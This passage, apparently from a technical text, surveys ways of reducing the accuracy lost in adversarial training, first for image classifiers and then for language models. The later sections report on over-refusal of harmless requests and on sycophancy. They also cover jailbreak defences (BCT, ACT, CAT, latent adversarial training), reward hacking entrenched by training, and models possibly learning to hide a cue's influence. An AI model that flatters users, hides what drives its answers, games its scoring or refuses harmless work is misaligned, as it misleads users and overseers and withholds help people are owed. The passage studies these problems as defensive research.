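To lose less accuracy when training for robustness, a designer can try to modify the training loss, the set of allowed changes, or the data and the network. Higher standard accuracy alone isn't enough evidence that a remedy works, because training with a smaller radius also raises it, usually while lowering robust accuracy. A fair comparison uses the same test radius, training data and network, and includes both accuracies. If one rises and the other falls, the remedy may only have traded one for the other, as changing the training radius does.

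If both rise, training has improved, but the classifier may still be learning the same invariance as before. The invariance itself becomes more correct only if we remove changes from S(x) that alter the correct answer or add changes that preserve it.

### Matching outputs instead of labels

Adversarial training compares the output on the attacked image with the label, while output matching compares it with the output on the original image. In the two-pixel model from the section on gradient penalties, the squared loss under the worst change was e² + 6|e|ε + 9ε², where e is the model's error on the original. Adding an output-matching penalty to the ordinary loss gives only e² + 9ε², which lowers the total in that example from 0.25 to 0.13. The omitted term, 6|e|ε, grows with the model's error, so adversarial training pushes hardest for invariance around images that the model already gets wrong.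 The output-matching penalty is equally strong around every image and needs no label.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) combined output matching with a search for the worst change to the input within an ℓ2 ball. "Virtual" refers to the labels, which the model supplies itself, not to virtual examples. Abu-Mostafa's 1992 invariance hint also compared two outputs without a label, but it used shifted copies drawn at random.

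The search can't start at the original image. The difference between the two outputs is zero there and can't be negative, so its gradient is zero too. The method therefore looks for the direction in which the difference curves upwards most steeply, using a standard technique called power iteration:

1. Draw a random direction of length 1.
2. Move the image a tiny distance in that direction and compute the gradient of the difference there.
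3. Rescale this gradient to length 1 and use it as the new direction. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if necessary.
4. Move the original image by ε in the final direction, and train the network to give the same output there as on the original.

Suppose the curvature is 9 along one pixel and 1 along another, and the random direction is (0.6, 0.8). The gradient in step 2 is then proportional to (9 × 0.6, 1 × 0.8) = (5.4, 0.8). One round reduces the angle between the chosen direction and the most sensitive one from 53 to 8 degrees. In practice one round was enough. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error was 14.18% with one round and 14.25% with four. Training takes at most three times as much computation as usual.

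Each row of the table gives test errors for networks of the same design. The middle column is for output matching with random noise of a fixed length.

| Task | Labelled images | Ordinary training | Random direction | Worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | – | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST | 100 | – | 6.81% | 1.36% |
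| House numbers | 1,000 | – | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |

The networks in the last four rows also trained on unlabelled images, which only the output-matching penalty can use. Virtual examples still helped. With a larger network and 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, adding shifted and mirrored copies lowered the error from 14.18% to 11.36%.

The designer still has to choose the radius. At the best radius for CIFAR-10, the altered images were "on the verge of total corruption", and a larger radius lowered accuracy. Miyato and colleagues chose the radius for standard accuracy and tested robustness only against their own kind of attack, so their results don't show how the method would do on a benchmark like RobustBench. When an attack had changed an image beyond recognition, the network trained with their method changed its answer more often than the ordinary network did,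 which is an encouraging sign about excessive invariance.

### Setting the price of robustness

TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses output matching to make networks robust. It minimizes

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in the ball of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term measures the loss on the original example, and the second measures how far an attack can move the output from its original value. They correspond to standard error and boundary error, which together make up worst-case error. The weight β sets how much the second term counts.

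The two ambiguous images in the previous section illustrate the effect of β. Giving a different answer for each image produced a standard error of 15% and a boundary error of 85%, while answering "3" for both produced 45% and 0%. If boundary error counts β times as much as standard error, the totals are 15 + 85β and 45. Answering "3" for both is better once β exceeds 30/85, or about 0.35. Plain worst-case error corresponds to β = 1.

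Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255) and tested it with a 20-step attack:

| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β increases robust accuracy but lowers standard accuracy, and the gain shrinks relative to the loss as β grows. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 gained 18 points of robust accuracy and lost 4 points of standard accuracy, while raising it from 2 to 5 gained 2.4 points and lost 3.5. On MNIST with a radius of 0.1, going from the lowest to the highest β lowered standard accuracy by only 0.25 points.

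TRADES can also do better than ordinary adversarial training on both standard and robust accuracy. In a comparison using a wide network of the same design, Mądry and colleagues' method reached a standard accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 47.0%. TRADES reached 88.6% and 49.1% with β = 1, and 84.9% and 56.6% with β = 6. However, the invariance it teaches is no more correct, because TRADES still penalizes changes in output throughout the norm ball, including at any images in it whose correct answer has changed.

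Output matching also works with known transformations. In *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) asked how best to measure the difference between the outputs. Under their assumptions, the worst-case error is at most the ordinary training error plus the summed absolute differences between the outputs on originals and on their worst copies, plus a term for model complexity. For training, they recommend the squared Euclidean distance between the raw class scores, which is easier to optimize. They found that networks trained on copies without such a penalty could be equally accurate but less invariant.

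They also propose using only the two extremes of a transformation, such as rotations of 0 and 60 degrees, to avoid searching for the worst copy. This relies on the assumption that the outputs differ most between those extremes. Engstrom and colleagues' tests cast doubt on this for ordinary networks, since the angles that fooled a network often formed several separate ranges.

### Protecting the response to the original

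Output matching can lower accuracy by making the network's response to the original image worse. Suppose one of the network's internal features is 1.0 on the original image and 0.2 under attack. A penalty on the squared difference raises the attacked value and lowers the original one. If the original value was helping to identify the object, lowering it makes the object harder to identify.

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, prevent this with a stop-gradient, which treats the original's features as fixed when computing the penalty's gradient, so only the 0.2 in the example moves. Without the stop-gradient, the penalty and the classification loss pushed more than 40% of the network's parameters in opposite directions.

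In their second change, Waseda and colleagues use separate batch normalization layers for original and attacked images during training and share all the other parameters. Batch normalization, which many image networks use, rescales each unit's values using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. Original and attacked images have different statistics, so a mean taken over both doesn't suit either kind. At test time, every image goes through the layers for attacked images, so there is no need to detect whether an image has been attacked.

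They tested the two changes on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and a radius of 8/255, measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack:

| Version | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matching features, neither change | 82.9% | 46.5% |
| Stop-gradient only | 82.5% | 45.2% |
| Separate normalization only | 84.4% | 48.0% |
| Both | 85.5% | 49.3% |

The stop-gradient alone made things worse because it also weakened the pull between the two sets of features, which increased the mismatch in their statistics. The full method, AR-AT, adds a small network that predicts the original image's features from those of the attacked image. It also matches features at several layers and shifts weight towards the attacked images as accuracy on the originals improves.

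The next table compares complete methods on CIFAR-10, again with a radius of 8/255 and AutoAttack. LBGAT trains a second network alongside the robust one, using only unaltered images. It trains the robust network to match its outputs on attacked images to the second network's outputs on the originals.

| Training | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-18, robust | Wide network, standard | Wide network, robust |
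|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 42.4% | 86.1% | 46.3% |
| TRADES | 81.3% | 48.5% | 84.3% | 51.8% |
| LBGAT | 85.0% | 48.9% | 88.2% | 52.6% |
| AR-AT | 87.8% | 49.0% | 90.9% | 50.8% |
| AR-AT with weight averaging | 86.4% | 50.3% | 90.1% | 54.0% |

AR-AT beat ordinary adversarial training on both measures for both networks. On the wide network, AR-AT was more accurate than TRADES and LBGAT but less robust. The last row reverses this, but it benefits from averaging the weights during training, which the other methods could also have used. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 reached 67.5% standard accuracy and 23.4% robust accuracy with AR-AT, compared with 55.8% and 19.5% with ordinary adversarial training.

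These gains came despite lower invariance. Waseda and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a network's features on original and attacked images, which is 1 when the features point in the same direction. It was 0.9985 for the plain penalty and 0.945 for AR-AT, whose features separated the classes better. Higher similarity does not guarantee better features, because a network can always become more invariant by discarding information.

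AdvProp, from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020), already used separate normalization. It trained on attacked images through their own normalization layers, which raised accuracy on ImageNet. AdvProp thus used attacked images as earlier methods used virtual examples, to improve accuracy.

Such a gain in accuracy can come without robustness. When Waseda and colleagues sent all test images through the batch normalization layers for originals instead of those for attacked images, their CIFAR-10 network's standard accuracy rose from 87.9% to 92.8%, but its accuracy under a 20-step attack fell from 52.1% to 2.0%. All the other parameters were the same. A designer who needs both properties therefore can't assume that a network will deliver the best result from each set of layers at once. Networks without batch normalization, which include most transformers,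 would need another way to separate the two kinds of image.

### Attacks that produce realistic images

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) changed the set of perturbations the network has to ignore, which changing the loss does not do. They assumed that realistic images lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels.

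Norm-ball attacks usually leave this surface almost at right angles. If the network does equally well on all realistic images near x, the loss doesn't change along any vector t tangent to the surface, so g·t = 0, where g is the gradient of the loss. An attack that follows g then moves at right angles to every t. When Stutz and colleagues looked for the realistic image closest to an attacked letter, they nearly always got the original letter back.

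To stay on the surface, their attack changes a short list of numbers that describes the image:

1. Train an encoder that turns images of one class into short lists and a decoder that turns the lists back into images.
2. Encode a training image.
3. Use gradient steps to change the numbers in its list, each by at most 0.3, so that the decoded image raises the classifier's loss.
4. Train the classifier on the decoded image with the original label.

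This attack produces changes such as a missing tail on an 8 or a missing collar on a pullover, rather than speckle. By the paper's definition, an altered image counts only if its original label is still the most probable. Under this condition, robustness need not reduce accuracy. The separate decoder for each class is supposed to guarantee this condition, but an imperfect decoder can produce an image that looks like another class.

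Training on these attacks made networks more accurate on ordinary test images, especially when training images were scarce. The gains were clearest on artificial images of the letters A to J, made by shifting, slanting, scaling and rotating characters from 1,000 fonts. They were smaller but still significant on handwritten characters, and mostly disappeared on clothing and faces, where the decoders were less realistic.

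On the handwriting and clothing images, Stutz and colleagues recovered the gain by replacing the decoder with known shifts, rotations, slants and scalings and training on the most harmful combination of them. This worked better than training on randomly transformed copies. Fawzi and colleagues had used essentially the same method in 2016. It fits the idea of adversarial training as a successor to virtual examples better than norm-ball training does, because the designer still supplies the changes and the search only picks the most harmful combination.

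Restricting attacks to the surface makes the learned invariance closer to the true one but gives up protection against speckle. Training on both surface and norm-ball attacks raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness to norm-ball attacks, compared with norm-ball training alone. Someone who has to defend against norm-ball attacks can therefore combine the two to trade some of that robustness for accuracy.

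Yu, Wu and colleagues (2019) treat the two kinds of change separately in *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*. They regard each observed image as a realistic image plus noise. One penalty applies virtual adversarial training along the tangent directions of the surface, and another applies it at right angles to them. In the two-pixel model, where a harmless shift had the tangent vector (0, 1), the tangent penalty would limit the second pixel's weight and the other penalty would limit the first pixel's.

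Kumar and colleagues had also combined a penalty along the tangents with a more general one. Yu and colleagues penalized the worst change instead of the average slope, and their combined method outperformed earlier methods for learning from few labels. In principle, a designer could allow large changes along the surface and only small ones away from it, which isn't possible with a single norm ball. But the tangent directions come from a generative model, so the method has the same weakness as the attacks on decoded images.

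### Treating difficult examples differently

A single radius may suit most images but be too large for some. Researchers have disagreed about how to treat training images close to the network's decision boundary. Some methods give these images more weight, while others give them less weight or a smaller radius.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested smaller training radii on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They selected the training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack a tenth of the usual size could make it misclassify. Reducing the training radius for these images to a tenth, or even to zero, had almost no effect on robust accuracy, and a suitable small radius improved standard accuracy. Reducing the radius for the remaining images made the network much less robust.

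Their explanation is that full-strength attacks on images near the boundary make the boundary more complicated without teaching the network anything that carries over to new images. They therefore fix a smaller radius for these images and add a penalty that works as follows:

1. Make two ordinary altered copies of an image, for example by cropping.
2. Attack each copy, then mix the two attacked copies in some proportion.
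3. Penalize the difference between the output on this mixture and the same mixture of the outputs on the unattacked copies.

If the network gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 for the two unattacked copies, an equal mixture of the attacked copies should get 0.8. Wang, Ye and colleagues want the internal features to change steadily as an attack changes the image, as long as the final answer stays the same, whereas TRADES and AR-AT train the network to keep the output or the features constant. The combined method gave a better trade-off than four standard methods and 14 recent ones on the image collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

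A smaller radius makes the invariance truer only if the image really is close to another class. Being close to the network's boundary is weak evidence of this, because the boundary may be in the wrong place. Fitting the radius to the network could then leave the network's mistakes unpenalized. Testing every image at the full radius, as the standard benchmarks do, guards against this but still counts the original label as correct when a perturbation changes the true class.

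Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, studied hard examples, which are images that a network keeps getting wrong during training. Their theory covers a linear classifier, where an example's influence on the weights is roughly proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class. If an attack lowers the margin by 1, this quantity rises from 0.38 to 0.62 for a hard example with a margin of 0.5, but only from 0.007 to 0.018 for an easy one with a margin of 5. Attacks therefore make hard examples even more dominant in training.

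On CIFAR-10, adversarial training fitted the 10,000 hardest images mostly by memorizing them. Late in training, robust accuracy on these images began to rise just as robust accuracy on the test images began to fall. The effect grew with the attack radius. Leaving hard images out of the later part of training improved accuracy on new images, more so for adversarial training than for ordinary training.

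Because the right number of images to remove is hard to find, Lee and colleagues keep them all and soften their labels. The harder the image, the less probability the network is trained to give its label. With ten classes, an easy image might have a target of 0.91 for its label and 0.01 for each other class, while a hard one might have 0.55 and 0.05. Teo and colleagues similarly use smaller penalties for mistakes on extreme copies.

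The softer label is more accurate if an image is hard because it is ambiguous or mislabelled. But if the image is hard because it shows something rare, such as an unusual breed of dog, softening the label weakens one of the few examples the network can learn from. Average accuracy could then rise while accuracy on rare cases falls, so the test should also measure accuracy for each class.

### Between the average and the maximum

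Training can also minimize a quantity between the average and maximum loss over S(x). One option is a power mean, which raises each loss to a power q, averages the results and takes the q-th root. In the first section's example, eight shifted copies of the digit 3 each had a loss of 0.1 and one had a loss of 3. The power mean is 0.42 for q = 1, 1.00 for q = 2 and 2.41 for q = 10, and approaches the maximum of 3 as q grows.

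Another option is to ignore a small share of the worst changes. Robey, Chamon and colleagues proposed balancing average and worst-case performance in *Probabilistically robust learning* (2022). If the classifier in the example is allowed to fail on 15% of the copies, the single bad copy no longer counts, and the highest remaining loss is 0.1. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites this paper and others on probabilistic robustness.

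Ignoring the worst few changes can be reasonable for a small set of known changes, if the designer can accept rare failures. In a norm ball, ignoring even a tiny share of the changes can remove nearly all protection against an attacker. The section on adversarial training described an MNIST classifier with 784 weights of equal magnitude, whose margin fell by 9.8 under the worst change. If training ignored only the worst millionth of the ball, the largest remaining drop would be about 1. A classifier with a margin of 2 would then withstand every change that training considered but fail against the sign attack.

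Such an objective loses less accuracy mainly because it requires less robustness. It suits accidental noise, where harmful changes are rare. An attacker can choose harmful changes deliberately, so they remain a threat even when they occupy only a small share of the ball.

### More images

More training data can reduce the loss of accuracy without weakening the requirement. On the artificial letters, Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial training needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of ordinary training. They also found that, for methods other than norm-ball adversarial training, adding images while keeping the network and training method fixed made the network more accurate and left its robustness to norm-ball attacks almost unchanged.

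The extra images don't all need labels. Zhang and colleagues note that the second term in TRADES can use unlabelled images directly, because it compares two outputs of the network. Wang, Ye and colleagues prove a related result for two bell-shaped classes: the extra unlabelled data needed to close the gap between the lower bounds on standard and robust error grows only with the square root of the number of input dimensions. The theorem leaves out a constant factor and photographs don't form bell-shaped classes, so it can't be used to calculate how many extra images a dataset such as CIFAR-10 needs.

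Output matching can't correct a wrong answer on an unlabelled image. If the network classifies an unlabelled cat as a dog, the penalty trains it to output "dog" throughout the ball around that image. The labelled images have to prevent such mistakes, so the method works best once the network is already fairly accurate.

Generated images can supply many labeled training examples, as they did for Bartoldson and colleagues' network, but a generator that produces the wrong object for a label adds the same kind of error as a transformation that changes the correct label. Even perfect extra data does not change S(x), so if that set is wrong, only a smaller or differently shaped set can recover the lost accuracy.

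## Applying the same choices to language models

A designer who wants a language model to ignore certain changes also has to choose S(x), but text doesn't vary smoothly the way a pixel's brightness does. S(x) can contain edits to the text that are known to be harmless, such as rewording it or adding a remark about what the user believes. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replace each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The model's layers turn the embeddings into further lists of numbers, called activations. S(x) can also be a norm ball around the embeddings or activations, though most points in that ball don't correspond to any text.

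*Position* (2026) writes the invariance requirement for known edits as f(g(x)) = f(x), where g is the edit. It treats sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, as a failure to meet this requirement.

Most questions to a chat model have many good answers, so there is no short list of labels. The training target is usually the model's own answer to the plain prompt, as in output matching for image models, or a refusal if the request is harmful.

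### Rewordings

A reworded question is like a shifted digit, but it is harder to check that its meaning is unchanged. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a language model to check that each paraphrase asks for the same information as the original. People also judged about 1,250 pairs, with 92% to 98% agreement depending on the dataset, so a few paraphrases may still change the question.

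Training on paraphrases makes models more consistent. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that small models trained this way became about as robust to rewording as larger ones. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier method that trains the model to give matching outputs for two formats of the same prompt. Agreement between formats rose by a relative 14.6% on 8 of 11 datasets.

### Ignoring the user's opinion

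Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to ignore a user's suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) has three steps:

1. Ask the model the plain question and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
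3. Train the model to give the recorded response to the altered question.

The program picks the suggested option at random, so nobody has to know the correct answer, and the suggestion is sometimes right. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests. It would then respond to the cue in a new way instead of becoming invariant to it.

Chua and colleagues measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when a cue favoured it. If it chose B 10% of the time without the cue and 33% with it, the effect is 23 percentage points. They trained a control model on its own answers to questions without cues. BCT training used only the first cue in the table.

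| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

For the third and fourth cues, the prompt made clear that the example or argument might be wrong. The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%, and the average effect of the untrained cues fell by 37%. The control accounts for part of both reductions. Variety in the copies also mattered. BCT used many wordings of the suggestion, and with only one wording, the effect of the untrained cues fell by 20% instead of 37%.

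The invariance from BCT did not extend to rewordings. Chua and colleagues asked each question in ten ways and measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero when they all agree. It was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either BCT or the control training. As with norm balls and rotations, training a model to ignore one kind of change did not protect it against another.

Accuracy on plain questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control's accuracy fell slightly further, to 61.1%, so the cues probably didn't cause the drop. The clearest harm was on tasks that require repeating a user's mistakes, where accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. On those tasks, the text that BCT teaches a model to ignore is part of what the user wants.

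### Matching outputs or activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's activations on the two prompts. The ACT loss is the average of

‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. Here h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model. Keeping h₀ fixed protects the response to the plain prompt, like the stop-gradient that Waseda and colleagues used in image networks.

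Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying the activations from the plain prompt into the model while it processed the altered one. With the copied activations, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, resisted a wrong suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%.

The two training methods reduced sycophancy about equally. Gemma 3 27B resisted 67.8% of wrong suggestions before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0% and had less room to improve, reaching 89.2% with BCT and 86.7% with ACT. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with BCT and 87.8% with ACT.

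They differed more on jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get the model to answer it. Irpan and colleagues trained only on requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when wrapped, so the target was always a refusal. The last two columns show how often the models answered harmless requests that look harmful, taken from two test collections.

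| Model | Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 11.0% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 56.3% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

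BCT stopped far more jailbreaks, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The two collections contain only 86 and 105 requests, so differences of a few points mean little, but this drop is well outside the margin of error. Some of the loss was avoidable, since other BCT settings gave up less helpfulness for a smaller gain in safety, and Irpan and colleagues did not use the usual remedy of adding harmless requests that look harmful to the training data.

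Training Gemma 3 4B with BCT to match outputs increased the distance between its activations on the two prompts, so a model can learn to give the same answer to both prompts while processing them differently. During ACT, the output-matching loss hardly fell.

### When the cue is right

A user's opinion is sometimes good evidence, so Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether trained models still follow correct suggestions. They compared BCT and ACT with two newer methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One matches attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The other, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to make the model give the suggested answer equally often with and without the cue. That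 paper also checks whether responses still mention the cue when it changes the answer, because training could otherwise teach a model to hide the cue's influence.

On questions that the models got wrong without help, they originally followed both correct and incorrect suggestions more than half the time. All four methods reduced both tendencies by about the same amount. If the user's suggestion is informative, this is excessive invariance. But suggestions in the training data were right on only 239 of 1,213 questions, slightly less often than a random pick among four options. Ignoring them was close to the best policy for those data, so the problem comes more from the choice of S(x) than from the training.

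The learned invariance also depended on where the cue appeared. Training always placed the cue before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the effect of wrong suggestions. The rate-matched Llama model depended least on position.

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) suggests that a model can learn to be more selective about which cues it follows. It uses reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to resist misleading cues. A correct expert endorsement raised the model's accuracy by 7.3 points before this training and by 12.7 points after it. These results aren't directly comparable with those for consistency training, which came from a different model and different cues.

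As in image networks, output matching can preserve an existing fault. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained 108 models to misbehave and then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but made sycophancy worse, with only 12% to 42% of runs reducing it, depending on the method. Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem on jailbreaks by keeping only prompts whose plain versions the model already handled well.

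### Norm balls around word vectors

Adversarial training on text began as a way to improve accuracy. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) applied adversarial and virtual adversarial training to the embeddings of a network that classified film reviews, in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They did not intend it as a defence, because a reviewer can choose only words, not arbitrary embedding vectors.

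Unlike pixel values, embeddings can change during training, so the model could make every allowed perturbation negligible by lengthening all its embeddings. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed average size. With 256 numbers per word, a typical embedding then has a length of about 16. A perturbation of radius 5, spread evenly over a review of average length (239 words), moves each word's embedding by 5/√239 ≈ 0.32, or 2% of the embedding's length.

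The test error on film reviews was 7.39% with ordinary training, 7.20% with random noise and 6.21% with adversarial training. With unlabelled reviews added, the error was 6.78% for random noise and 5.91% for virtual adversarial training. On a smaller collection of short reviews, virtual adversarial training raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%, perhaps because the penalty on the unlabelled reviews outweighed the loss on the few labelled ones.

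Adversarial training also changed which words lay close together. Miyato and colleagues found that "bad" was the third-closest word to "good" after ordinary training and the nineteenth-closest after adversarial training. Suppose the embedding of "good" is (0.8, 0.3) and that of "bad" is (0.7, −0.1). The distance between them is about 0.41, so a ball of radius 0.5 around "good" contains "bad", and the classifier would have to treat the two words alike. Moving the embeddings apart removes this conflict. The distance between two images of digits is fixed in pixel space, so training cannot move them apart there.

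*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to larger pretrained language models. Its method takes several gradient steps and trains on the altered embeddings from every step. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, it raised the average score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. The paper contrasted these gains with the losses of accuracy on images. Part of the difference may come from how the radius is chosen. Miyato and colleagues chose theirs for accuracy on held-out reviews, whereas image researchers usually fix it in advance to measure robustness.

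### Defending chat models

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used perturbed embeddings to make chat models refuse harmful requests more reliably. For each harmful training prompt x, a ten-step gradient search finds a change δ to the embeddings that makes a particular harmful reply as likely as possible. Their method CAT then minimizes

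−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(good reply | harmless prompt)

The first two terms train the model to refuse throughout the ball around x. The third trains it normally on harmless prompts, because earlier work found that models could otherwise learn to refuse everything. A variant, CAPO, omits the harmless prompts and instead penalizes departures from the original model.

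Searching over embeddings takes far less computation than searching over text. CAT and CAPO both needed at least 299 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on altered text. In the table, the column for harmful requests shows the average over four kinds of text jailbreak, none of which CAT or CAPO used in training.

| Model | Training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
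|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 69.4% | 97.5% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 67.3% | 65% | 11.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 67.2% | 90% | 4.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 60.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 56.7% | 99% | 3.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 61.7% | 42.5% | 25.6% |

Invariance in the embedding ball thus carried over to real text, though MMLU scores fell by 2 to 4 points. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the CAPO training without the search, the model was hardly more robust than before training, so the perturbations were essential. Larger radii made models more robust but less capable in general, the same trade-off as in images. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation for the robustness to altered text. For simplified linear transformers, it proves an upper bound on the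 error under such alterations that falls as the training radius in embedding space grows.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed the activations at four layers inside the model, each within its own ℓ2 ball, on the theory that activations represent more abstract features than embeddings do. They combined these perturbations with refusal training and embedding perturbations on Llama-3-8B. The average attack success rate over six tests (five jailbreaks and plain harmful requests) was 19.6% for the original model, 6.0% after refusal training alone and 1.8% with the perturbations added. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones. Training with the perturbations took nine times as much computation as refusal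 training alone.

Later work combines the two kinds of set or reduces the computation needed. *MixAT* (2025) trains on reworded prompts together with perturbed embeddings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a running time comparable to CAT's. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) restricts the defence to low-rank updates, which have far fewer adjustable numbers. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) perturbs activations while training on only 66 statements about personality traits, none of which mentions a harm. Its training takes 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 45 to 90 minutes for earlier latent training and 5 to 11 hours for CAT.

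### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. It is a form of excessive invariance, since the model still refuses when it should answer. For example, Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". The harmful prompts in its training data were mostly commands, so the model had apparently learned to treat the grammar of a command as a sign of harm. Tramèr and colleagues' digit classifiers similarly relied on easy substitutes for the real evidence.

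The standard MMLU test did not detect this fault, and the R2D2 model scored higher than the original Zephyr. The test usually omits the formatting that marks a message as part of a chat, and the R2D2 model refused mainly when that formatting was present. When it was included, the model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions. The original Zephyr refused none, and the Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217, although it had answered nearly all the harmless requests in the table. A fair test of how much adversarial training reduces a model's usefulness therefore has to use the same chat format as the safety test and include harmless requests worded like the harmful ones.

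*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) tries to reduce over-refusal by training models to reason about ambiguous requests. The model learns to consider unsafe readings without letting them determine its reply, so the reply can depend on the user's likely intent rather than on alarming words.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. The model that refused the most harmless requests still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones. Across the models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), so frequent refusal is not a reliable sign of safety. But the models differ in their training data and methods, so this result doesn't rule out a trade-off within a single method. When Irpan and colleagues applied BCT to Gemini, it complied with fewer harmful requests but refused more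 harmless ones.
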